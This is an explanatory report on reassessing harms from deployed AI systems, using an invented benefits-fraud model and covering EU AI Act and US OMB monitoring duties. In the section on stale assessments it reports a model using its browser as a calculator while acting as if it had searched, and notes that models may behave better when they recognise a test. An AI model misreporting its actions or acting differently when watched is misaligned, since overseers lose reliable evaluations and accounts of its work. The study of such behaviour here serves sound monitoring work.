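# Reassessing harms and controlling quality in AI systems after deployment

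## What ongoing harms assessment is and why launch assessments go out of date

Ongoing harms assessment means finding out whom an AI system harms while it is in use, how badly and how often, and correcting or stopping the system when the findings call for it. Organisations often start this work before launch by writing down which people they expect the system could hurt, what will protect those people, and how many errors they are prepared to accept. Once the system is shaping real decisions, its operators can compare these forecasts with what happens and learn about problems that nobody forecast.

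Suppose a benefits agency buys a model that scores each new application for signs of fraud. Caseworkers investigate the applications it flags and withhold payment until they finish. The agency's launch assessment forecasts that one honest applicant in twenty will be investigated and that the delays will be short. A year later, the agency can't tell from the assessment whether either forecast is still true, so someone has to check how many honest applicants are being investigated and how long their payments are delayed.

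### The basic terms

Two organisations are usually responsible for a system. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it in its own work. These definitions follow the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's account of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. One organisation can fill both roles. If the invented agency had commissioned its own model and run it under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

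Affected people are everyone whose interests the system touches, whether or not they use it or know about it. At the invented agency, the caseworkers are the users. The applicants and the children who depend on their payments never see a score, but they are all affected people. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025), has separate headings for directly affected parties and other interested parties.

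*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definitions of harm and incident used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The definitions cover four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and damage to property, communities or the environment. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms. If the event could plausibly lead to harm but has not, it is a hazard. Because the definition of an incident includes use as well as malfunction, a model can run exactly as its provider designed it and still lead to an incident, for example when a wrongful flag (a legitimate application sent for investigation)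 delays money that someone needed for medicine.

An operator can learn little from a count of incidents without knowing the exposure, meaning the number of people, decisions or conversations in which the harm could have occurred. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) illustrates this with conversational AI. Estimated harm rose between two periods, but estimated use rose significantly faster, so estimated harm per use fell. Some harms never reach an incident register because they are too private or diffuse for anyone to report. The paper's example is self-harm linked to chatbots, which has to be found through surveys or data from the companies that run the chatbots.

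An impact assessment is a written estimate of a system's possible harms and benefits, who bears them, and how the organisation will manage them. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, describes an assessment that a team fills in when it frames the problem, checks again once it has trained and tested the model, and revisits repeatedly after the system goes live. Reassessment happens after launch, when the team compares the assessment with what has happened to people and revises it. ISO (2025) also recommends assessing throughout a system's life.

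Monitoring is a broader term, which *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses for any measurement, continuous or not, made once a system is at least partly in operation. Quality control is narrower and means checking the running system's output against set standards and correcting departures from them. At the invented agency, quality control would catch a flag based on a misread income field. It would probably not reveal that the agency's definition of a suspicious income pattern affects seasonal workers most, because those flags would all meet the standard.

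### Working, harming and complying

People often treat three questions as one: whether the system works, whether it hurts anyone, and whether it complies with the rules. A reassuring answer to one can lead them to miss a bad answer to another.

A prediction model can cause harm even as its accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to its end-stage cancer patients and wants to treat fewer of them. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and it reserves treatment for the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.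 Those patients die sooner, as the model predicted. The model now separates long survivors from short survivors even better than before, so a team that tracked only this kind of accuracy would conclude that the model was a success.

A model that helps patients can also look less accurate after launch. If doctors give an effective drug to the patients whom a model marks as likely to have a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, so the model's predictions look worse. The formal results show that good accuracy after launch cannot by itself rule out harm. They do not show how common the problem is, because they rest on simplifying assumptions (before the model was used, either everyone got the treatment or nobody did, and patients differ in a single yes-or-no feature).

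The hypothetical agency could comply with every legal documentation requirement and still flag honest people at twice the rate it forecast. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a related problem with how the AI Act treats agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The Act relies largely on reports that companies file before a product reaches the market. Authorities may therefore hold information that was accurate when filed but misses the most consequential effects, since many of an agent's risks appear only in a particular setting and keep changing there.

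### How a launch assessment goes stale

Sometimes the world changes while the system stays the same. Leslie and colleagues give the example of models that estimate the risk of abuse or neglect in children's social care. A parent's own placement in foster care as a child has proved to predict this risk, but that link depends on foster care having served children badly in the past. If a reform improves foster care, the link weakens, and a model that still relies on it will flag families for a risk that has fallen. Statisticians call this kind of change drift.

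The system can also change when its surroundings don't. A clinical AI system changes when someone updates its model, instructions or tools. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) adds a less obvious case, a change in the record templates that the system reads, which a hospital may not think of as an AI update. Updates can introduce entirely new faults that an assessment of the previous version would not include. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe one that arrived with GPT-5.1, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

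A system can gradually take on new purposes without any technical change. For example, a manager at the invented agency might start using the fraud scores to decide which applications to process first, putting those with low scores at the front of the queue. The launch assessment covered the harm of being investigated, but not the harm to people who now wait longer because of a middling score. Some of these new uses are foreseeable, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

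People also adapt to the system. Applicants may learn which answers attract a flag and word their forms accordingly, and caseworkers who come to trust the flags may look less hard for innocent explanations. The system's outputs also affect the data. The invented agency investigates only what the model flags, so its records of proven fraud gradually fill with the kinds of fraud the model already finds. If the provider retrains the model on those records, the next version will tend to miss the same kinds of fraud as the last.

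Some harms are also unlikely to turn up in testing because they are rare. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss (the chance of seeing it is about one in ten). Tests can also be unrealistic. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) criticises a health test for assuming that users type one clean prompt with all the relevant information and then follow the advice perfectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Models can also often distinguish tests from real conversations, so they might behave better when they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model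 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

Williams and colleagues provide one of the more direct measurements of error in pre-release forecasts. They replayed past ChatGPT conversations with a new model writing the next reply, counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the counts with what happened after release. Over three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for the calculator trick, with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 and a real rate of 35.2. The team attributes this mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system, so the forecast was already wrong at release rather than one that became outdated later.

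Their evidence that assessments go out of date is that, for the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more within the life of a single release than from one release to the next, although the largest shifts came with new releases. OpenAI was also adjusting the running systems in those months, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Even so, an operator who reassesses only when a new version arrives would probably miss much of the variation.

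### What NIST found about monitoring

Operators looking for an established method of ongoing harms assessment will not find much. This is the main finding of a survey by Rao and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. They drafted a set of monitoring categories from 23 papers, then held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These figures sum to 216, though the survey gives the total as over 250.) They expanded the literature review to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, which resulted in six categories.

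| Category | NIST's question | A possible measure at the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of flagged applications that prove fraudulent |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Applications that never received a score |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether caseworkers understand a flag and ever overrule it |
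| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to tamper with scores |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether letters to applicants meet the legal requirements |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether eligible people stop applying |

Harm to an individual is not one of the six categories. A wrongful flag falls partly under functionality and partly under human factors, while a participant's question about whether certain groups suffer more adverse events appears under large-scale impacts. Anyone using the six categories as a checklist would benefit from asking who was harmed under each one.

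Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". Participants were unsure what to measure, who should measure it and how to respond to an anomaly. "Does continuous really mean continuous?" one asked. The correct answers needed to check a system are often late, expensive or never available. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the papers, which Rao and colleagues see as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them.

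NIST surveyed opinion and literature, using near-verbatim notes instead of recordings, and did not test any monitoring method. It also focused mainly on generative AI. Automated monitoring tools already exist for older kinds of machine learning, though Rao and colleagues think they cover only a small part of what more advanced systems need. The hypothetical agency, with its single fraud score, is therefore better placed to monitor its system than the operator of a chatbot.

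### Counting errors

Most measurement of a system that sorts cases into two groups starts from four counts. The invented figures below cover one month at the agency, when 200 of 10,000 applications were fraudulent. "Positive" means only that the model raised a flag.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 (true positives) | 490 (false positives) | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 9,310 (true negatives) | 9,350 |
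| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The 490 false positives are the wrongful flags. Four rates follow from the table:

- Prevalence is the share of all applications that are fraudulent: 200 / 10,000, or 2%.
- Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent applications that the model flags: 160 / 200, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate applications that the model flags: 490 / 9,800, or 5%.
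- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct: 160 / 650, or about 25%.

So the launch forecast holds, with one honest applicant in twenty under investigation, and yet three flags in four are wrongful. The reason is that honest applicants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, and a small percentage of a very large group is still a lot of people. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

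If fraud falls by half, to 1% of applications, and the model's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same, the unchanged model flags 80 fraudulent applications and 495 legitimate ones. Its positive predictive value drops to 14%, so about six in seven flags are wrongful. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here, because in the original month the model was right about 94.7% of applications, while a model that never flagged anyone would have been right about 98%.

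In practice, investigating flagged applications fills in only the top row. Unless the agency also investigates some applications that the model passed, it never learns about the 40 frauds the model missed, and it can only guess at sensitivity and prevalence.

### The cycle of work

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with monitoring and review running alongside. Article 3 of the AI Act defines post-market monitoring as a similar loop, in which providers collect and review experience from use to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. For a system already in operation, the work has six steps.

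1. Plan. Before launch, the agency turns each forecast in its impact assessment into something it can count, and names who will count it. Leslie and colleagues would have it set the date of the first reassessment at this point too, sooner where the possible impact is greater.
2. Measure. It tracks errors, exposure and changes to the system.
3. Listen. It gathers complaints, appeals and reports from caseworkers and applicants, which can reveal harms that nobody thought to count. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position*, a paper on what governments should monitor, argue that accurate impact assessments need evidence that connects the use of AI to its effects, so the complaints are worth most when the agency can match them to its measurements.
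4. Reassess. It reopens the impact assessment and revises who bears which harms, how severe they are and how likely.
5. Decide. Someone with the authority to do so chooses whether the system continues, changes, runs under restrictions or stops.
6. Act. The agency carries out the decision and puts right what it can for the people already harmed. If the system stays in use in a changed form, the old forecasts no longer describe it, and planning begins again.

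## What laws and standards require, and how far organisations comply

The law requires some organisations to carry out parts of this cycle. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for providers and deployers of high-risk systems, which it treats as a serious threat to health, safety or fundamental rights. In the US, a White House memorandum sets similar duties for federal agencies. Both require monitoring and impact assessments that are kept up to date. Neither sets a numerical threshold, such as a rate of wrongful flags, at which an operator must act.

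### When the EU's rules apply

Two annexes to the AI Act determine which systems are high-risk. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, policing and access to essential public services. The fraud model at the invented benefits agency would probably fall under Annex III, because it affects whether and when people receive their money.

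The timetable changed in July 2026, when the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act.

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, which on paper includes providers' monitoring (Article 72) and incident reports (Article 73) |
| 2 September 2027 | The European Commission's deadline for guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template |
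| 2 December 2027 | The main high-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The main high-risk duties for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | The last date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

It is hard to say whether anyone has to follow Articles 72 and 73 of the European Union's AI Act yet. Article 113 sets the Act's general start date and lists the exceptions, which do not include these two articles. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change the general date. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), interprets the postponement as limited to Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, lists both articles as applicable to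 Annex I products since 2 August 2026.

Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act, which cover monitoring and reporting, are in force but may apply to few or no systems until December 2027. Most of the Chapter III rules that decide which systems count as high-risk don't apply yet, and neither do the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check. Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III duties begin, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems already running in 2026 appear to fall under this exemption. The Commission does not seem to have settled the question, so a cautious provider would start monitoring and reporting now.

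The exemption also lets a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system keep selling the same type and model after the start date without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. For systems intended for public authorities, this ends on 2 August 2030, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If the invented agency launched its model in 2026 and nobody redesigned it, the agency could run it for about four years before the high-risk duties applied. Because the exemption depends on whether the design changes, it does not account for drift.

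### What providers must monitor and report

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. The data can come from deployers or other sources, but the duty doesn't cover the sensitive operational data of law enforcement agencies. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must do all this under a written plan that is part of the system's technical documentation.

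The data is meant to let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. This is narrower than finding out whom the system harms. The provider of the invented agency's model could confirm every month that the false positive rate matched the documented 5% without ever finding out what happened to the 490 applicants whose payments stopped.

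The original Act required the Commission to impose a single template for monitoring plans. The European Union replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, partly so that providers could tailor monitoring to their own organisation. The guidance is due three months before the Annex III duties begin, so a provider that waits for it will have little time to prepare.

Article 73 deals with serious incidents. These are incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the European Union's *Article 73*, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. It has to report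 as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest permissible dates are:

- 2 days after learning of a disruption to critical infrastructure, or of a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of law that harms people in several EU countries);
- 10 days after learning of an incident in which someone died;
- 15 days after learning of any other serious incident.

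The reporting period can start when the deployer learns of the incident, even if the provider hasn't heard about it. If the invented agency waited two weeks to pass on a report, its provider might have a day left. The provider can send an incomplete report first and follow it with a full one.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes, even if the change is an urgent fix for a dangerous fault. The regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

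Under Article 73, providers of AI in medical devices need to report only breaches of fundamental rights, as do providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. Under the Omnibus, some providers report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI. These are mainly cases where one company makes both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model underneath it, or where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

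A single wrongful flag at the invented agency probably would not be a serious incident. It might become one if the delay left someone without medicine and seriously ill, or if the flags fell on one ethnic group in breach of discrimination law. Providers need guidance on borderline cases like these, and DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports broad industry criticism of the definition's vague terms.

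The Commission was supposed to issue that guidance by August 2025. It published a draft in September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and took comments until 7 November. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (European Commission, 2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should let regulators spot harmful patterns. Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission's page still presented the guidance as a draft in late May 2026, and no final version seems to have followed.

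### What deployers must do, and when to correct or suspend

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it operates. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the regulator and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately.

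Corrective action is mainly the provider's job. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers.

Article 27 requires public bodies and certain private companies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. If, while using the system, they consider that any part of the assessment has changed or is out of date, they must update it. The article sets no interval for checking, so an organisation that never checks will never trigger the duty to update.

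The European Union has made this assessment easier to write by letting deployers cross-refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law may already require. The AI Office will also provide a questionnaire. Reusing the privacy assessment avoids duplicate work, but it may contain little about other harms, such as how losing benefits for a month affects someone.

Articles 20, 26 and 27 are in Chapter III, so they apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027. If Article 73 already binds providers, then until that date a provider could have to report an incident to the regulator even though its deployers have no duty under the Act to tell the provider about it.

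One of the Omnibus changes, the new Article 4a, helps deployers measure harm. To find out whether a system's errors fall mainly on one ethnic or religious group, an agency may need sensitive personal data that privacy law restricts. The article allows but does not require deployers to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under conditions such as tight access controls and deletion afterwards. The recitals, which explain the law's reasoning, cite biased eligibility and risk-scoring tools as a reason for the change.

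### What US federal agencies must do

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually known as M-25-21, sets the rules for US federal agencies. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees how agencies operate. The memorandum's main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including detecting fraudulent use of government services. If the invented agency were a US federal agency, its model would therefore be presumed high-impact and subject to these safeguards.

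Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment must include a schedule for periodic reassessment and describe the reassessment that will follow a significant modification. A modification is significant if it changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. It can be a change to the software or to the purpose or context of use. If a manager at the invented agency used the fraud scores to order the queue, that could therefore require reassessment.

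Once the system is running, the agency must test it and have people review it periodically, where feasible, to look for adverse effects, including possible violations of privacy and civil rights law. Vought also requires monitoring that can detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or its context, which covers most of the ways a launch assessment goes out of date.

Someone at the agency who took no part in developing the system must review the impact assessment, but the memorandum gives this reviewer no power to block the system. The agency records the reviewer's comments and passes them to the official who signs to accept the risk. People affected by a decision made with AI should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The agency can use an existing appeals process for this. Users and the public should also be able to submit feedback.

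Agencies had one year, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. Agencies also need a plan for suspending high-impact AI that performs below an appropriate level, and they must stop using it if they cannot mitigate the risks properly. Vought leaves them to decide what level is appropriate.

There are three ways for an agency to keep using AI without following all the practices:

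- Waiver. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must make the case in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. The agency publishes a summary.
- Reclassification. An agency can determine that a use on the presumed list is not really high-impact, because the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the decision. It must document this and publish a summary.
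- Pilot. A trial of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer approves it. Where possible, people must be able to choose whether to take part, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable.

The invented agency might try to reclassify its use of the model as not high-impact, on the grounds that caseworkers decide who has committed fraud and the model only suggests which applications to investigate. This argument would be weak because the agency stops payment as soon as the model flags an application, and Vought states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

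The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the high-impact practices. It also creates no rights for the public, so applicants can't enforce it themselves.

### Other rules and standards

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, Article 55 requires its provider to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

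The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It defines "undue delay" through deadlines for a first report: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Companies that sign the code also agree to update the risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

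Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before launch and publishes the result. After launch, it must monitor outcomes, offer people a way to challenge decisions, and review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes.

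The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI as a whole, and independent auditors can certify organisations that meet them. It requires impact assessments at planned intervals and when the organisation proposes significant changes. Another international standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on how to carry out these assessments. Both standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires an organisation to follow them.

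| Rule | What triggers reassessment | What forces a stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The deployer considers part of its fundamental rights assessment out of date | The deployer has reason to think that use presents a risk, or the provider must withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act |
| OMB M-25-21 | The agency's own schedule, or a significant modification | Missing minimum practices without a waiver, or risks that the agency can't properly mitigate |
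| EU general-purpose AI code | Six months passing for the most capable models, or evidence that undermines the case for accepting the risk | Unacceptable systemic risk, for which the remedies include restricting or withdrawing the model |
| Canada's directive | The department's schedule, or a change in functionality or scope | No set level of harm |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Planned intervals, or proposed significant changes | Nothing automatic, but the organisation must correct departures from the standard |
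| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance only, which recommends assessment throughout the system's life | Nothing |

OMB has the clearest rule in the table for when an agency must stop using a system, and it depends on whether the agency has followed the required practices. An agency must stop using a system that lacks an appeals process even if the system rarely hurts anyone, but it can keep using one that leads to investigations of thousands of honest people if it has completed every step and an official has accepted the risk. An operator that wants to stop a system at a certain level of harm has to set that level itself.

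### Whether US agencies met the deadline

OMB's deadline offers a rare chance to see what happens when duties of this kind take effect. FedScoop, a news outlet that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April 2026 and compared their answers with their published inventories of AI uses. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes individual agencies but does not total the results.

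Some agencies reported full compliance. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply, and its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage, which exempted them from the requirements.

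In other cases an agency's statement did not match its inventory. NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but the inventory showed that it was still developing monitoring protocols and had not completed an independent review. The State Department retired one high-impact use that it had been piloting. Its other two met some of the requirements, but the inventory had no information about an appeals process for either. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements.

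Several agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it for two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Reclassification removes the duty to monitor for harm, so an agency's reasons for it are worth checking. These changes may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. The General Services Administration's inventory doesn't group uses by risk, so a reader can't tell which ones the rules cover.

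Five departments neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory: Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them through biometric matching. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, rejected the shutdown as an excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

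Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop describes only one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy waived independent review for a document search tool that it did not class as high-impact. An agency whose high-impact system did not meet all the requirements was supposed to obtain a waiver or switch the system off, but some agencies seem to have done neither.

FedScoop's evidence comes from inventories and press offices, so it shows whether agencies recorded the required steps. It can't show whether the monitoring at Veterans Affairs would catch a harmful tool, or whether the departments that stayed silent had done the work without publishing it. Some agencies may also have completed missing steps since April.

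US regulators had authorised more than 1,451 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of 2025. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies relevant to AI governance in US hospitals. It found that continuous surveillance was underused, that devices did not always perform in practice as they had at approval, and that checks for bias between patient groups were often missing. The studies were too varied to pool into a single rate. Survey figures on how many hospitals monitor their AI also need careful reading, because a hospital that checked one model once and one that tracks every model might both answer yes.

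### Whether the duties are too heavy or too weak

In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union argued for relief because technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late. It said this made the burden on companies heavier than expected, since they had to prepare for requirements without knowing what would satisfy them. The European Commission also estimated that its proposals would cut compliance costs across the EU. Vought makes a related argument in the US, that agencies should remove bureaucratic bottlenecks and keep safeguards in proportion to the risk.

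Opponents of the delay worried that people would lose protections in the meantime. In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), the civil liberties group Liberties urged the Commission to make fundamental rights assessments robust, enforce incident reporting under Article 73 and reject calls to "stop the clock". In the US, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that without such measures some of the government's riskiest tools have no real oversight. He added that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, when the Biden administration issued an earlier version.

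The EU postponed the deployer's duty to tell a provider about a serious incident together with duties that depend on missing standards. The missing standards are a convincing reason to postpone the duties that depend on them, because it's hard for a provider to prove that a system is accurate enough when nobody has defined "enough". They are a much less convincing reason to postpone incident reporting by deployers, which mostly requires a contact address.

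The US experience also gives only limited support to the idea that workload is the main obstacle. If it were, gaps should have appeared first at Veterans Affairs, but the department recorded compliance for 90 uses, while NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency each had gaps with one use. Veterans Affairs may have had more staff for the job, or may have filled in its forms less critically.

The more serious weakness is that the organisation using the AI makes most of the important judgements about itself. Under the EU's rules, the deployer decides whether its rights assessment is out of date. Under OMB's rules, the agency decides whether a use is high-impact, chooses a reviewer from its own staff and accepts the risk on behalf of people who have no right to enforce the rules. An agency that relies on a system has a reason to find that it works well, although self-assessment is cheaper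 than outside inspection and the agency usually knows its system best.

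## Turning the launch assessment into a monitoring plan

Before launch, an organisation can write a monitoring plan that states what it will measure and the result at which it will stop the system. This leaves it less room to excuse a bad result when it judges its own system. Such plans seem to be rare, at least in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

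Stanford Health Care, a US hospital system, uses monitoring plans for its AI systems. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) explains that each plan specifies what staff will measure, when they will review it, who must act if the measurements change and what they should do. A benefits agency can build the same kind of plan from its impact assessment by giving each predicted harm a line in a register.

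### The harm register

A harm register is a table with one line for every harm that the launch assessment predicts. The agency breaks each forecast, even a vague one such as "investigations may distress some honest applicants", into nine fields:

- Affected people: who bears the harm.
- Route to harm: the steps that lead from the system's output to the harm.
- Indicator: what the agency counts.
- Denominator: the exposure by which it divides the count.
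- Baseline: the value of the indicator at launch, and under the process that the system replaces.
- Data source: where the figures come from.
- Frequency: how often someone looks at them.
- Owner: the person who reads the figures and must investigate a bad one.
- Authority to stop: the person who can suspend the system.

The baseline is the easiest field to lose, because once staff stop working the old way, nobody can measure how well it worked. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops asked, "Were performance baselines established?" and wanted operators to set "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction.

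Amsterdam measured its baseline before it tried out Smart Check, a model that picked welfare applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city also tested the caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they deploy such a system. A city official told the journalists that more than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing.

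The city then lost the comparison. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot in 2023, so the city could no longer set one against the other. (The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, so the accounts differ on this point.)

### Three lines for the invented agency

The invented benefits agency, now described with weekly rather than monthly figures, receives 1,000 applications a week. The model flags 100 of them, and 60 of those flags are wrongful. If the agency switched the model off, its fallback would be to have caseworkers select applications by hand. They would also flag 100 a week, and about 80 of those flags would be wrongful. The model therefore finds 40 frauds a week instead of about 20, and subjects about 20 fewer honest people to an investigation.

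Three lines of the agency's register might look like this. They include warning and stop levels, which the agency sets once it has its baselines.

| | Wrongful investigation | Going without money | Giving up on benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people | Honest applicants | Wrongly flagged applicants and their children | Eligible people who withdraw or never apply |
| Route to harm | The model flags a legitimate application, and an investigator demands records and interviews | Payment stops during the investigation | People fear an investigation or can't face the paperwork |
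| Indicator | Wrongful flags | Payments on hold for more than 30 days | Withdrawn applications (an indirect sign) |
| Denominator | 100 flags | 100 wrongful flags | 100 flags |
| Baseline | 60 with the model, 80 with manual selection | 10 with either | 4 with manual selection |
| Data source | Closed investigation files, plus a second check of a random sample | Payment records | Application records, plus a survey through advice centres |
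| Frequency | Weekly | Weekly, and the same day for a serious case | Monthly, with the survey twice a year |
| Owner | Quality manager | Head of payments | Head of outreach |
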